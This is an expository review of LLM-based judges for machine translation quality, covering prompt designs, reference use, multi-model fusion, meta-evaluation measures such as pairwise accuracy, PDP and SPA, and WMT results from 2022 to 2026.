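Two WMT teams turned off reasoning in their judges. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA-NeMo’s WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission*, found that Qwen3-14B judged worse in its reasoning mode. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, also tested the effect of more reasoning, and entered the 2026 campaign using GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. They publish no figures for this comparison. They chose the cheapest of the options that performed about equally well, so their choice suggests that reasoning helped little, rather than that it did harm. They prompted the model for a score without any list of errors,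 which left it less to reason about.

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* that reasoning models tended to reason too long about easy translations and marked errors where human annotators had found none. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic chains of reasoning that follow the steps of a human annotator. The reasoning became about 35 times shorter, and agreement with experts improved, by 8.7 points for a model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning also trained the models in MQM scoring, so the improvement can't be attributed to shorter reasoning alone.

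Much of the disagreement is due to differences in the models and measures used. The clearest gains appear when large commercial models rank whole systems, and the reported losses involve a small open model and single segments. Like Gemma, o3 may have seen the 2022 data in training. Jawade and Wolfe found that asking models without built-in reasoning to explain each error did not consistently help.

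### Source, reference or both

Whether a human reference helps a judge depends on the model's size. Zhan and colleagues gave four reasoning models the source, the reference or both, along with the translation. They used WMT's MQM data of 2024 for three language pairs. The figures are averages of system-level and segment-level agreement with the experts, in %:

| Judge (parameters) | Source only | Reference only | Both |
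|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 68.8 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| QwQ (32 billion) | 68.3 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama (8 billion) | 61.1 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (7 billion) | 54.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |

The two small models worked best when they saw the reference without the source. Comparing two texts in one language is easier than comparing texts in two. The difference appeared only at system level. On single segments, both models had exactly the same score whatever they were given, which suggests that they could hardly tell individual translations apart.

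The large models judged best when they saw the source text but no reference translation. MQM annotators don't see a reference either, so a judge working from the source does the same task. References can also contain mistakes. Still, adding one lowered the large models' performance by only about a point.

Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues (2024) found in *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?* that small open models of an earlier generation judged translations best when given both the source and the reference. For Estonian to English, scores from OpenChat 3.5, which has 7 billion parameters, correlated with human DA scores at 0.54 when the model was given only the source, 0.58 with only the reference and 0.70 with both. Adding lists of wrong words or a summary of the annotation guidelines did not consistently improve the results further.

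The two studies disagree about whether a small model should see both texts, and their data may explain why. Qian and colleagues used corrected machine output as references. If the editors started from the translation under evaluation, every difference between that translation and its reference points to an error. An independent reference, like those in the WMT test sets, differs from a good translation in many harmless ways. The tasks also differed, since Qian and colleagues asked for one number and Zhan and colleagues asked for a list of errors.

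### One translation or several at once

Annotators often see several translations of a passage side by side. Popov and colleagues put two Russian translations of a passage into one call and had the model write a separate error report for each. This improved ranking by accuracy and by fluency for all three models they tried. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 59.3% to 67.0% for accuracy and from 67.0% to 73.9% for fluency. The error lists became more precise but less complete, so F1 didn't improve. With Gemini 3 Flash, precision rose from 49.1 to 53.7 and recall fell from 38.9 to 32.5. Swapping the order of the translations made no significant difference.

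Yan and colleagues tried comparison on a larger scale, with all competing translations of a document. Qwen3-14B first marked errors in each translation separately, as in GEMBA-MQM, and then judged again with the competitors in view. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Without a second stage, tau averaged 0.826 for systems and 0.412 for documents over three language pairs. (These averages come from the individual results in the paper, which itself prints 0.836 and 0.425.) The second stage had three versions:

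- Re-ranking, in which the model sees the first ranking and may adjust it, changed little (0.832 for systems and 0.406 for documents).
- Group scoring, in which the model sees all the error lists without their scores and rates every translation in one pass, did best on systems (0.924) and worst on documents (0.292).
- Relative scoring, in which the model rates one translation again after seeing the errors and scores of the others, reached 0.886 and 0.416.

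Yan and colleagues conclude that comparison helps only if the second judgement stays close to the first. That holds for documents, where even relative scoring gained almost nothing. However, the team built these "documents" artificially, by joining separately translated segments and adding up their penalties. Group scoring was the best of the four methods for someone who only wants to rank systems.

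A trained metric allows a cleaner test of comparison, because researchers can train two versions on the same data. *PEAR* (2026) presents a reference-free metric that reads the source and two translations, *a* and *b*, and predicts the difference between their human scores. If annotators gave them 80 and 65, the correct output is +15, or −15 with the order reversed. Training includes the penalty

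(*d*<sub>ab</sub> + *d*<sub>ba</sub>)²,

where *d*<sub>ab</sub> and *d*<sub>ba</sub> are the predictions for the two orders. The penalty is zero only if they are exact opposites, which discourages the metric from favouring whichever translation comes first.

Giving a metric more than one translation at a time slightly improved its scores on WMT's 2024 data. The 560-million-parameter metric scored 80.9% at system level and 57.9% at segment level, compared with 80.0% and 57.2% for a version with the same encoder and training data that was given one translation at a time. The difference is statistically significant, and a gain also appeared with larger models and with extra training data.

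Comparing every system with every other takes many comparisons, since 20 systems form 190 pairs. The *PEAR* experiments instead compared each system with a single fixed translation, which takes only 20 comparisons per segment. The fixed translation could be a human reference or machine output, and even using a very weak system's output barely changed how well the metric ranked against other metrics. Tan and Monz (2025) also use pairs to train their metric, ReMedy, but it then scores one translation at a time, so scoring requires no pairwise comparisons.

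### One call or several

Extra calls to a model can divide the work, check it or repeat it. Popov and colleagues compared several such designs with a single call to GPT-5.4 (figures in %):

| Design | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Separate calls for errors of meaning and other errors, then a merged list | 41.0 | 51.1 | 45.5 |
| Second call adds missed errors | 58.4 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
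| Second call adds and edits errors | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Three runs of one model, Claude merges | 57.0 | 45.9 | 50.8 |
| Three different models, Claude merges | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Three different models, GPT-5.4 merges | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Five different models, Claude merges | 62.6 | 42.1 | 50.3 |

Dividing the work lowered F1, and a second pass by the same model changed it by less than a point. The best design, ORBIT-MC (for "multi-call"), has Claude Opus 4.6 merge its own error list with those from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple majority vote wouldn't work because two models can mark the same error with different boundaries, categories and severities. Adding Grok-4 and Kimi K2 raised recall but also produced more false alarms.

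Using different models beat repeated runs of one model by only 1.3 points. The choice of the model that merges the lists made a larger difference. With GPT-5.4 in that role, three models together did no better than GPT-5.4 alone, so part of ORBIT-MC's gain may come from Claude's skill in sorting the lists rather than from the variety of judges. Zhan and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a second model, Qwen-2.5, to turn a reasoning model's error list into a score. The results closely matched those of Qwen-2.5 judging alone, so it was unclear what the reasoning model contributed.

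Averaging scores is simpler than merging lists. When Jawade and Wolfe averaged three runs of o4-mini, segment-level accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.3%, while system-level accuracy stayed at 88.0%. Averaging the scores of o1, o3 and o4-mini gave 57.1% at segment level, higher than any of the three alone. At system level it gave 89.8%, lower than o3 alone, because the average included the weaker judges' scores. System-level scores are already averaged over segments, which evens out much of the random variation.

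The advantage of fusion also shrinks outside the Russian data. ORBIT-MC costs about twenty times as much to run as the single-call ORBIT-SC with GPT-5.4. It had a higher F1 for English to German (39.7 against 39.2) and Czech to German (30.4 against 28.3), but the two were level for Chinese to English, and ORBIT-SC did better for English to Italian and English to Chinese.

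## How is a judge's agreement with experts measured?

The accuracy figures and correlations quoted so far come from several formulas, and a judge that does well on one can do badly on another. Meta-evaluation measures how well a judge agrees with human ratings. It starts from two tables of scores, one from the annotators and one from the judge, each with a row for every translation system and a column for every source segment. Segment-level measures compare the scores of individual translations, and system-level measures compare each system's average score.

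The table shows three translations of the pharmacy notice from earlier, with made-up scores from an ESA annotator and two judges. The "narrow" judge gives nearly everything 90 or 95, as GPT-4 did with the first GEMBA prompts. The "wide" judge uses more of the scale.

| Translation | Annotator | Narrow judge | Wide judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "As an exception, the pharmacy closes at 5.30 p.m. today." | 100 | 95 | 85 |
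| B: "The pharmacy closes today by way of exception at half past five." | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C: "The pharmacy close today by way of exception at half past six." | 45 | 90 | 40 |

The narrow judge overlooks the wrong closing time in C. The wide judge catches it, but prefers the awkward B to the natural A.

### Pairwise accuracy and ties

An annotator ranks three translations, A, B and C, from best to worst, which gives three pairs to compare. The narrow judge agrees with the annotator on two pairs but rates B and C as tied. The wide judge also agrees on two pairs but prefers B to A.

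For years WMT used versions of Kendall's tau to score such results. If *C* is the number of pairs that the judge and the annotator put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, the 2013 version is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

This formula ignores ties, so the narrow judge gets a perfect 2/2 = 1 and the wide judge gets (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Several other campaigns counted a tie in the judge's scores as a mistake, which would lower the narrow judge's result to 0.33 too. No version gave a judge credit for a tie when the annotators had also scored the two translations equally.

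Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed pairwise accuracy instead:

accuracy = (*C* + *T*) / number of pairs,

where *T* is the number of pairs that tie in both sets of scores. Both judges in the example get 2/3, or 67%. WMT calculates this figure separately for the translations of each source and then averages over the sources, so nobody compares a translation of an easy sentence with a translation of a hard one.

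Ties are too common to ignore. In WMT's 2022 English to German data, the two translations had the same MQM score in 53% of pairs, mostly because neither contained an error. GEMBA with GPT-4 gave tied scores to 69.6% of pairs, and the trained metric COMET-22 to 1.3%. GEMBA's rank among 18 scorers therefore depended on how ties were treated. It came first under the version of tau that WMT used that year, 15th under an older version that penalises ties, and sixth under the new accuracy measure.

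That first place was partly an artefact of how tau is averaged. If a judge gives every translation of a source the same score, tau is undefined, and the source drops out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit this. Rounding MetricX's scores to a few evenly spaced values raised its correlation sharply, because sources with translations of similar quality dropped out.

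Accuracy creates its own problem for trained metrics, whose long decimal scores almost never tie. Deutsch and colleagues solve it with tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by at most a threshold *ε*. The procedure tries the score differences in the data as thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. The best threshold was 0.04 for MetricX, 4 points for GEMBA with GPT-4 and 15 points with GPT-3.5.

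These thresholds fit one dataset and may not suit another. For the metric BLEURT-20, the English to German threshold worked nearly as well on another year's data, but the Chinese to English one did not, probably because the share of tied pairs rose from 23% to 41%. Accuracy figures also need a baseline. On the English to German data, a scorer that gave every translation the same score reached 53.4%, and the best metric reached 60.5%. An accuracy in the high fifties can be a good result on such data, although it looks close to chance.

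### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of a mistake. The narrow judge fails on a pair that the annotator separated by 45 points, and the wide judge on a pair only 10 points apart, yet both lose the same credit. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, introduced Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) to take size into account. PDP is the Pearson correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, between the annotators' score differences and the judge's. Each pair enters in both directions, for example as +10 and −10, so the differences average zero and the formula reduces to

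PDP = Σ*hm* / √(Σ*h*² × Σ*m*²),

where *h* is the difference between two translations of the same source in the human scores and *m* is the difference in the judge's scores.

For the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C, the annotator's differences are 10, 55 and 45. The narrow judge's differences are 5, 5 and 0, so its PDP is 325/507 = 0.64. The wide judge's differences are −5, 45 and 50, so its PDP is 4,675/4,841 = 0.97.

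PDP pools the differences from all sources before it calculates the correlation. Suppose the test has a second source, whose three translations get 100, 100 and 99 from the annotator, 95, 95 and 90 from the narrow judge, and 88, 90 and 90 from the wide judge. The results over both sources are:

| Measure | Narrow judge | Wide judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 83% | 33% |
| Pairwise accuracy after tie calibration | 83% | 50% |
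| PDP | 0.47 | 0.96 |

The narrow judge orders all three new pairs correctly, so its accuracy rises. Its PDP falls because it scores a perfect translation five points above both a translation with a one-point blemish and one with a wrong closing time. Averaging a separate Pearson correlation for each source would not show this and would give the narrow judge 0.82, because human scores within the second source differ by at most one point.

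DiIanni and Deutsch found the same contrast in WMT's 2024 English to German data. They built scorers that each used only the errors experts had marked in one category. The scorer based on punctuation errors, which are frequent but deduct only 0.14 points each on average, ranked third of 23 by accuracy and 15th by PDP. The scorer based on the 39 "non-translations", which deduct 25 points each, ranked 16th by accuracy and second by PDP. PDP therefore suits a user who worries about serious errors, while accuracy better measures a judge's ability to separate nearly equal translations.

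PDP's weakness is its sensitivity to extreme values. In tests with artificial noise, a single extreme score lowered PDP more than it lowered pairwise accuracy. DiIanni and Deutsch consider this tolerable because researchers can find such scores by inspection and cap them.

### Sentinel metrics

Nobody knows the true ranking of judges, so researchers can't check a measure of agreement against it. Stefano Perrella and colleagues proposed an indirect test in 2024. They trained sentinel metrics, which are scorers that are given too little information to judge a translation properly. One gets only the source, another only the reference, and a third only the translation. If a measure ranks a sentinel above serious metrics, it probably rewards something other than the ability to judge translations.

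The source-only sentinel gives all translations of a sentence the same score, so it can't distinguish good translations from bad ones. Yet when DiIanni and Deutsch calculated one Pearson correlation over all the raw scores of the English to German data, the sentinel reached 0.262 and ranked 13th of 26, ahead of chrF and BLEU. It had learned which sentences are hard to translate, and hard sentences get lower human scores on average. Its correlation falls to zero under PDP, which compares only translations of the same source. Any correlation over raw scores from many different sentences can likewise come partly from predicting difficulty.

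Pairwise accuracy ranks the translation-only sentinel too high. This scorer can detect clumsy wording but cannot check the meaning, yet it ranked sixth by accuracy, one place above a GEMBA-ESA judge and five above COMET-22. Under PDP it ranked 16th. For Japanese to Chinese it fell from 12th by accuracy to 21st by PDP, but for English to Spanish it rose from 10th to seventh. DiIanni and Deutsch trust the Spanish result less because so many of those translations had perfect human scores. PDP has therefore not clearly passed this test on data with many perfect scores, which is the kind that strong translation systems produce.

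### Soft Pairwise Accuracy

The system-level percentages in the earlier sections are also pairwise accuracies. They compare systems' averages over many segments, and these averages rarely tie, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out. But under system-level accuracy, a judge gets the same credit for correctly ranking two clearly different systems as for correctly ranking two that the experts could hardly separate.

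Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a comparison of confidence. For each pair of systems, a program shuffles which system produced which translation, segment by segment, and recalculates the difference between the two averages. It repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real lead. A value of 0.01 means strong evidence that the first system is better, 0.99 means strong evidence that it is worse, and 0.5 means that the scores don't separate the two. The program does this for the human scores and for the judge's scores, and Soft Pairwise Accuracy (SPA) is the average over all pairs of

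1 − |*p*<sub>human</sub> − *p*<sub>judge</sub>|.

Here is an invented example with three systems:

| Systems | *p*, human | *p*, judge | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| X and Z | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Y and Z | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The judge ranks X above Z, as the experts do, but loses credit because its confidence is low. It picks the wrong winner between Y and Z, but the penalty is small because the experts had no clear preference either.

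SPA also separates judges more finely than plain accuracy does. On WMT's 2022 English to German data, which covers 14 systems, plain accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, with five metrics tied at one value, while SPA gave each metric a different score. Across six datasets, there were 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics with SPA. Thompson and colleagues left reference-free metrics out of these tests, so the gain may differ for judges that work without a reference. WMT adopted SPA as its official system-level measure in 2024.

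High SPA values need careful reading. A judge that rated all systems equal would have a p-value of 0.5 for every pair and an SPA of at least 0.5, or higher if the experts were also unsure. A judge can also do well despite separating individual translations poorly. Suppose a judge uses only two scores: it gives 95 to 60% of one system's 1,000 translations and to 50% of another's, and 90 to the rest. The averages are 93 and 92.5. Random shuffling would almost never produce a gap that large, so the judge counts as highly confident that the first system is better.

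*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) evaluates a metric by how many human ratings its scores can save, rather than by agreement.

### Matching error spans

Precision, recall and F1 require a rule for deciding when a judge and an expert have marked the same error, and researchers disagree about the rule. Suppose an expert marks only "half past six" in translation C, a span of 13 characters. The F1 of a judge that marks one span then depends on the rule as follows:

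| Judge's span | Exact boundaries | At least one shared character | Credit in proportion to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "half past six" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "six" | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| "by way of exception at half past six" | 0% | 100% | 53% |

In the last column, "six" has full precision but a recall of only 3/13. The long span has full recall but a precision of only 13/36. Another option is to compare the sets of marked characters and ignore where one span ends and the next begins. A judge that marked "half", "past" and "six" as three errors would then get 92%, although the expert marked only one error. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, describes the same trade-off between exact boundaries and character overlap.

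In a 2026 paper on span-level evaluation, Perrella and colleagues recommended proportional credit, which they called MPP, because the one-character rule favours long spans. Popov and colleagues kept that rule for their main results because two people can recognise the same error but highlight different amounts of text. In their data, the choice of rule changes whether a third expert outscores the judges based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Under the one-character rule, the expert had an F1 of 45.5, below both judges. With proportional credit, the expert's precision and recall give an F1 of about 40, above Gemini's 39.6 and Claude's 36.8. When GPT-5.4 matched the spans by meaning, the expert scored 53.1 and three judges scored between 51.7 and 54.1, but GPT-5.4 was itself one of those judges.

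Developers can also tune a judge to the measure used to score it. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) covers error detection in dialectal Arabic. In that paper, widening the marked error spans raised the score by 0.0090 under a measure based partly on character overlap, but by only 0.0019 under MPP.

The span task of WMT26 (2026) uses MPP with severity weights of 1 for a major error and 0.25 for a minor one. If an expert marks a wrong hour as a major error and two wording problems as minor errors, a judge that finds only the wrong hour, with the right boundaries and severity, has a recall of 1/1.5 = 67%. With equal weights, its recall would be 33%.

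The score also depends on how it is averaged. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) uses a per-segment F1 that is 1 when neither the judge nor the expert marks anything. On a test set where half the segments are free of errors, a judge that never marked an error would average 50%. If the expert found no errors in a segment, a judge that marks one character gets the same score as one that marks the whole sentence. WMT26 instead averages over all spans in the test set, so a judge that marks nothing has a recall of zero.

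For a user who only wants to know whether a translation can go out unedited, the position of the errors is irrelevant. WMT26 has a separate task for this, with the Matthews correlation coefficient as its measure:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of error-free segments that the judge passes and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of flawed segments that it passes and rejects. If 80 of 100 segments are error-free and the judge passes 70 of them along with 5 flawed ones, the coefficient is 1,000/1,732 = 0.58. A judge that passed everything would be right 80% of the time, but its coefficient would be 0 by convention.

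### Comparing results across campaigns

WMT has changed its measures and its data. *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) reports that the official measures of the 2023 campaign included pairwise accuracy at the system and segment levels, with tie calibration for segments. The 2026 campaign averages PDP and SPA for its score-prediction task. The gold annotations moved from MQM to mostly ESA in 2025, and to a contrastive form of ESA in 2026. The 2026 campaign also adds new languages, such as Northern Sámi and Armenian, and its references are edited machine translations or synthetic texts.

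The effect is visible in chrF, whose formula stays the same every year. DiIanni and Deutsch report a PDP of 0.30 for English to German in 2023, 0.19 for the same pair in 2024 and 0.09 for English to Spanish in 2024. For the 2026 campaign, *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, gives chrF a PDP of 0.60, averaged over eight language pairs. Differences in the test, rather than an improvement in chrF, explain the higher 2026 figure. References made from machine output may resemble the translations under test more closely, and the languages, the human protocol and the grouping of the translations also differ.

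The way errors are converted into a score has also changed. WMT26 deducts 10 points out of 100 for each major error in a submitted error list and 2.5 for each minor one, so translation C loses 15 points for its three errors, compared with 7 under MQM.

Researchers can't measure progress by comparing agreement figures from campaigns that used different measures, human annotation protocols or language pairs. To tell whether a new judge is better than an old one, they have to run both on the same translations and measure each one's agreement with the same human annotations, using the same formula.

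## How closely do judges agree with expert annotators?

Since GEMBA appeared in 2023, LLM judges have ranked whole translation systems much as experts do. They have been weaker at judging single translations, where simple metrics that compare a translation with a reference still agreed more closely with annotators in 2025. In 2026 the strongest judges led on both tasks without using a reference, but the organisers had also changed the human protocol, the references and the measure.

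### Ranking systems, 2022 to 2024

Kocmi and Federmann tested GEMBA on the WMT22 data after that campaign ended. According to Jawade and Wolfe, the data cover 54 systems and about 2,000 sentences for each of three language pairs: English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. GPT-4 agreed with the MQM annotators on the order of systems more often than the largest MetricX did, but on single English to German sentences it ranked sixth of 18 scorers when ties were counted.

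A judge can be unreliable on single sentences and still rank systems well. Suppose one system has the better translation of each of 100 sentences, and a judge picks that translation 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, the judge has about a 97% chance of picking the better system on more than half of the sentences. Averaging over sentences doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as overrating one system's style.

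An entry in the 2026 campaign shows that a system ranking depends little on individual scores. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) prompted GPT-4.1 mini separately for errors of accuracy, fluency and consistency. The accuracy prompt contains the source and the translation, while the other two contain only the translation. The consistency check covers the whole document and tests whether names and terms stay the same. Adding this check changed 10.1% of the segment scores, but no two systems swapped places in the average ranking.

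The 2023 WMT campaign tested GEMBA-MQM more strictly, because participants submit their scores before they can see the human ratings. Based on preliminary results, Kocmi and Federmann reported that it was state of the art at ranking systems. But they advised researchers to be careful about using it to prove that one method beats another, because it relies on GPT-4, a proprietary model that outsiders can't inspect.

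By 2024 many of the translations under evaluation came from LLMs, but metrics fine-tuned on older output still did well on English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. On single English to German segments, a GEMBA-ESA judge ranked above COMET-22 by pairwise accuracy, but not above the sentinel metric that reads only the translation. Prompted judges were therefore competitive in 2024 but had not overtaken the best trained metrics.

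### 2025: references still help

The 2025 campaign is hard to compare with earlier ones because its segments were longer, most of its ratings used ESA, and the organisers chose source texts for their difficulty. Lavie and colleagues report that large LLMs ranked systems well, but that reference-based baselines outperformed them on single segments.

Surprisingly, a count of shared characters beats a large language model at this task, probably mainly because the count uses a reference translation. The reference settles points such as the meaning of *halb sechs*, which a reference-free judge has to infer, and a long passage contains many such points. Lavie and colleagues also name robustness across languages as a major challenge. An average over many language pairs includes some that the model handles poorly, where a reference should be most useful.

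chrF scores a translation against a reference, while a judge such as GEMBA-MQM uses a different method and has no reference. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences, so it doesn't show that chrF's method is better. Users who need to evaluate new texts can't use a reference-based metric until someone has supplied a reference.

### The 2026 campaign

WMT26 covers 21 language pairs and asks participants to prioritise eight: Czech to German, Czech to Vietnamese, Chinese to Japanese, and English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Indonesian and Northern Sámi. The three main tasks are predicting a score, marking error spans and identifying error-free segments. The organisers dropped English to Korean because they couldn't obtain human ratings, and English to Japanese because they weren't sure of getting them.

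The WMT26 organisers chose contrastive ESA (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026) for the human ratings. Annotators see three translations of a passage at once, along with the surrounding document. Judges have to predict the resulting scores (WMT26, 2026).

The organisers' results are in *Findings of the WMT26 Shared Task on Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Systems*. The figures below are second-hand. They come from *Hy-MT3*, in which the Chinese technology company Tencent reprints part of a table from that paper. They cover only the score-prediction task and average the eight priority pairs:

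| Judge or metric | Reference-free | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Yes | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning | Yes | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| bytepop_pro10 (ensemble) | No | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.826 |
| chrF | No | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | No | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | No | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | Yes | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
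| xCOMET XXL | No | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Yes | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The first three are nearly tied. The 0.002 gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol is too small to show which is better, and *Hy-MT3* reprints no significance tests. *Hy-MT3* describes Gemini 3.6 Flash as the top official submission, but WMT26 had announced the same model as a baseline, so the leading entry was probably a general-purpose model that the organisers prompted themselves.

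The judges' lead is now largest on single segments, where they were behind in 2025. Gemini is 0.135 ahead of chrF on segments and 0.034 ahead on systems. Squaring the PDP values shows that Gemini's score differences, once rescaled, account for about 54% of the variation in the annotators' score differences, and chrF's for about 36%. Some of the remainder is inconsistency among the annotators, which no judge could predict.

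When comparing systems, Gemini's p-values differ from the annotators' by 0.076 on average, and chrF's by 0.110. The results are this close partly because the systems vary so widely. The rankings by Kim and colleagues include both strong commercial models and open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and even a crude metric can usually rank those two groups correctly. High SPA on such a varied set doesn't guarantee that a judge can separate the two best systems.

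Tencent also tested its own judge, TransRubric, on the same data. TransRubric has a model check each translation against a list of possible problems, name the type and severity of each one it finds, and give a score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the backbone and no reference, it reached 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems, an average of 0.832. That average would be the highest in the table, but the test wasn't blind because the official results were already available. The gain of 0.002 over the other Gemini judge is also far too small to show that the rubric is better.

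### Are compact open models competitive?

The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and a compact model needs far less hardware than the largest ones. If the claim holds, a translation company could run a good judge on its own computers without sending confidential texts to an outside provider.

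The rows in *Hy-MT3* can't confirm the subtitle's claim. The only clearly open LLM judge among them is gemba-poly, which has a 70-billion-parameter Llama backbone and scores below chrF. WMT26 had also planned to run the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 as baselines, but both are missing from Tencent's selection. Gemma 4 has versions with 31 billion parameters or fewer, and Qwen 3.6 has one with 27 billion, so the claim may well be based on models like these. It is also unclear whether "competitive" in the subtitle means close to the best commercial judges or only better than older metrics, which would be a much weaker claim.

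Earlier results make the weaker reading plausible. On the WMT22 data, Jawade and Wolfe's fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranked translation systems slightly better than GPT-4o with a GEMBA-MQM prompt, but much worse than the reasoning model o3. These results suggest that a small open model could match a large commercial model of the previous generation, but not the best one available.

### Better models or an easier test?

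The 2026 results suggest that references still carry a lot of information, even when they are corrected machine translations or synthetic. COMET-22, which uses a reference, averages 0.736, while CometKiwi-22, which doesn't, averages 0.575. Both are trained metrics from the same family and year, and *Hy-MT3* lists the same encoder for both, though they differ in other ways. The best LLMs, however, no longer need a reference to beat chrF. Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2024 data, where small models did better with a reference and large ones did slightly better without.

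*Hy-MT3* also gives no results for Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol with a reference, which might improve them further, especially in languages where they perform less well. The ensemble bytepop_pro10, which isn't marked as reference-free, came within 0.004 of Gemini, so the table shows that judges can work well without references, but not that leaving references out improves their judgments.

Poor references are unlikely to be the main reason the judges beat the other metrics, since chrF depends entirely on the reference and still reached 0.890 on systems. Trained metrics were also at a disadvantage because their training data is mostly single sentences, while the 2026 test has long passages and several new language pairs. This may be why xCOMET XXL scored below both COMET-22 and chrF, despite being a much larger model than COMET-22.

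The choice of measure could also have changed the ranking. PDP, which replaced pairwise accuracy for single segments, should suit a judge that catches serious errors but gives many good translations the same score. But PDP doesn't always favour LLM judges, since gemba-poly trails chrF by 0.091 on segments and narrowly on systems.

The best evidence that the models themselves have improved comes from this older Llama-based judge. Its PDP was 0.226 lower than Gemini 3.6 Flash's on the same test, with neither using references. Part of that gap could come from the prompts, but two different setups with Gemini differed by only 0.008, so the underlying model probably accounts for most of it. If every 2026 judge had been as weak as gemba-poly, reference-based baselines would have led again, as they did at the segment level in 2025. On the WMT22 data, o3 also beat GPT-4o with the same prompt, although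 both models may have seen that public test in training.

The new test alone raised chrF's PDP by at least 0.30 over its 2023 and 2024 results, more than the gap between the Llama and Gemini judges. Contrastive annotation may be one cause. People who score three translations side by side probably apply the same standard to all three, which reduces the noise in the differences between their scores. *Hy-MT3* describes the 2026 measure as "screen-based" PDP, which suggests that it compares only translations that an annotator saw together.

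Better models therefore seem to explain most of the change in what ranks first, but the high scores are due at least as much to the new test.

### Marking the same errors

Finding errors has been harder for judges than scoring translations. Lavie and colleagues reported that detecting errors accurately and balancing precision with recall remained challenges in 2025. On that year's English to Italian data, for example, a judge using Popov and colleagues' brief prompt found half of the errors that annotators had marked, but only about one in seven of the spans it flagged matched an annotation.

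Part of the difficulty is that the campaign's format requires each span's position, given as the number of its first character and the number just after its last. LLMs process text in chunks of several characters and are bad at counting individual characters. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models on MQM and ESA data. For every model, at least 80% of the stated positions didn't match the words the model had quoted.

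In the flawed pharmacy notice, "half past six" runs from position 48 to 61, counting from zero. If a judge quotes these words but gives the positions as 41 to 54, it marks "ion at half p" instead. Only six of those thirteen characters fall within the correct span, so the judge would get 46% credit for location even if it had identified the error correctly.

The researchers corrected this by searching the text for the quoted words and using the position of the first match. Kim and colleagues also search for the quoted text, but they look first for a longer stretch and then for the error within it. This helps when a word occurs more than once. If a translation repeats "in Vienna" by mistake and the judge flags the second occurrence, a search for those words alone would mark the first.

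Omissions have no span in the translation, so WMT26 participants state separately whether each translation contains no omission, a minor one or a major one. A judge that locates an error correctly but assigns the wrong severity gets only partial credit. *Hy-MT3* reprints no results for this task, so it does not show whether the models that improved so much at scoring have also become better at locating errors.

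For the task of identifying error-free segments, WMT26 (2026) counts a segment as error-free only if its human score is at least 85 and the annotator marked no error spans. Judges are not allowed to use reference translations, because the task simulates a company deciding which translations to publish without a human check. A judge that produces scores needs a cut-off, and the best cut-off can change when the human annotation protocol does. A judge that marks errors needs no cut-off, but it rejects a segment if it marks even one trivial error.

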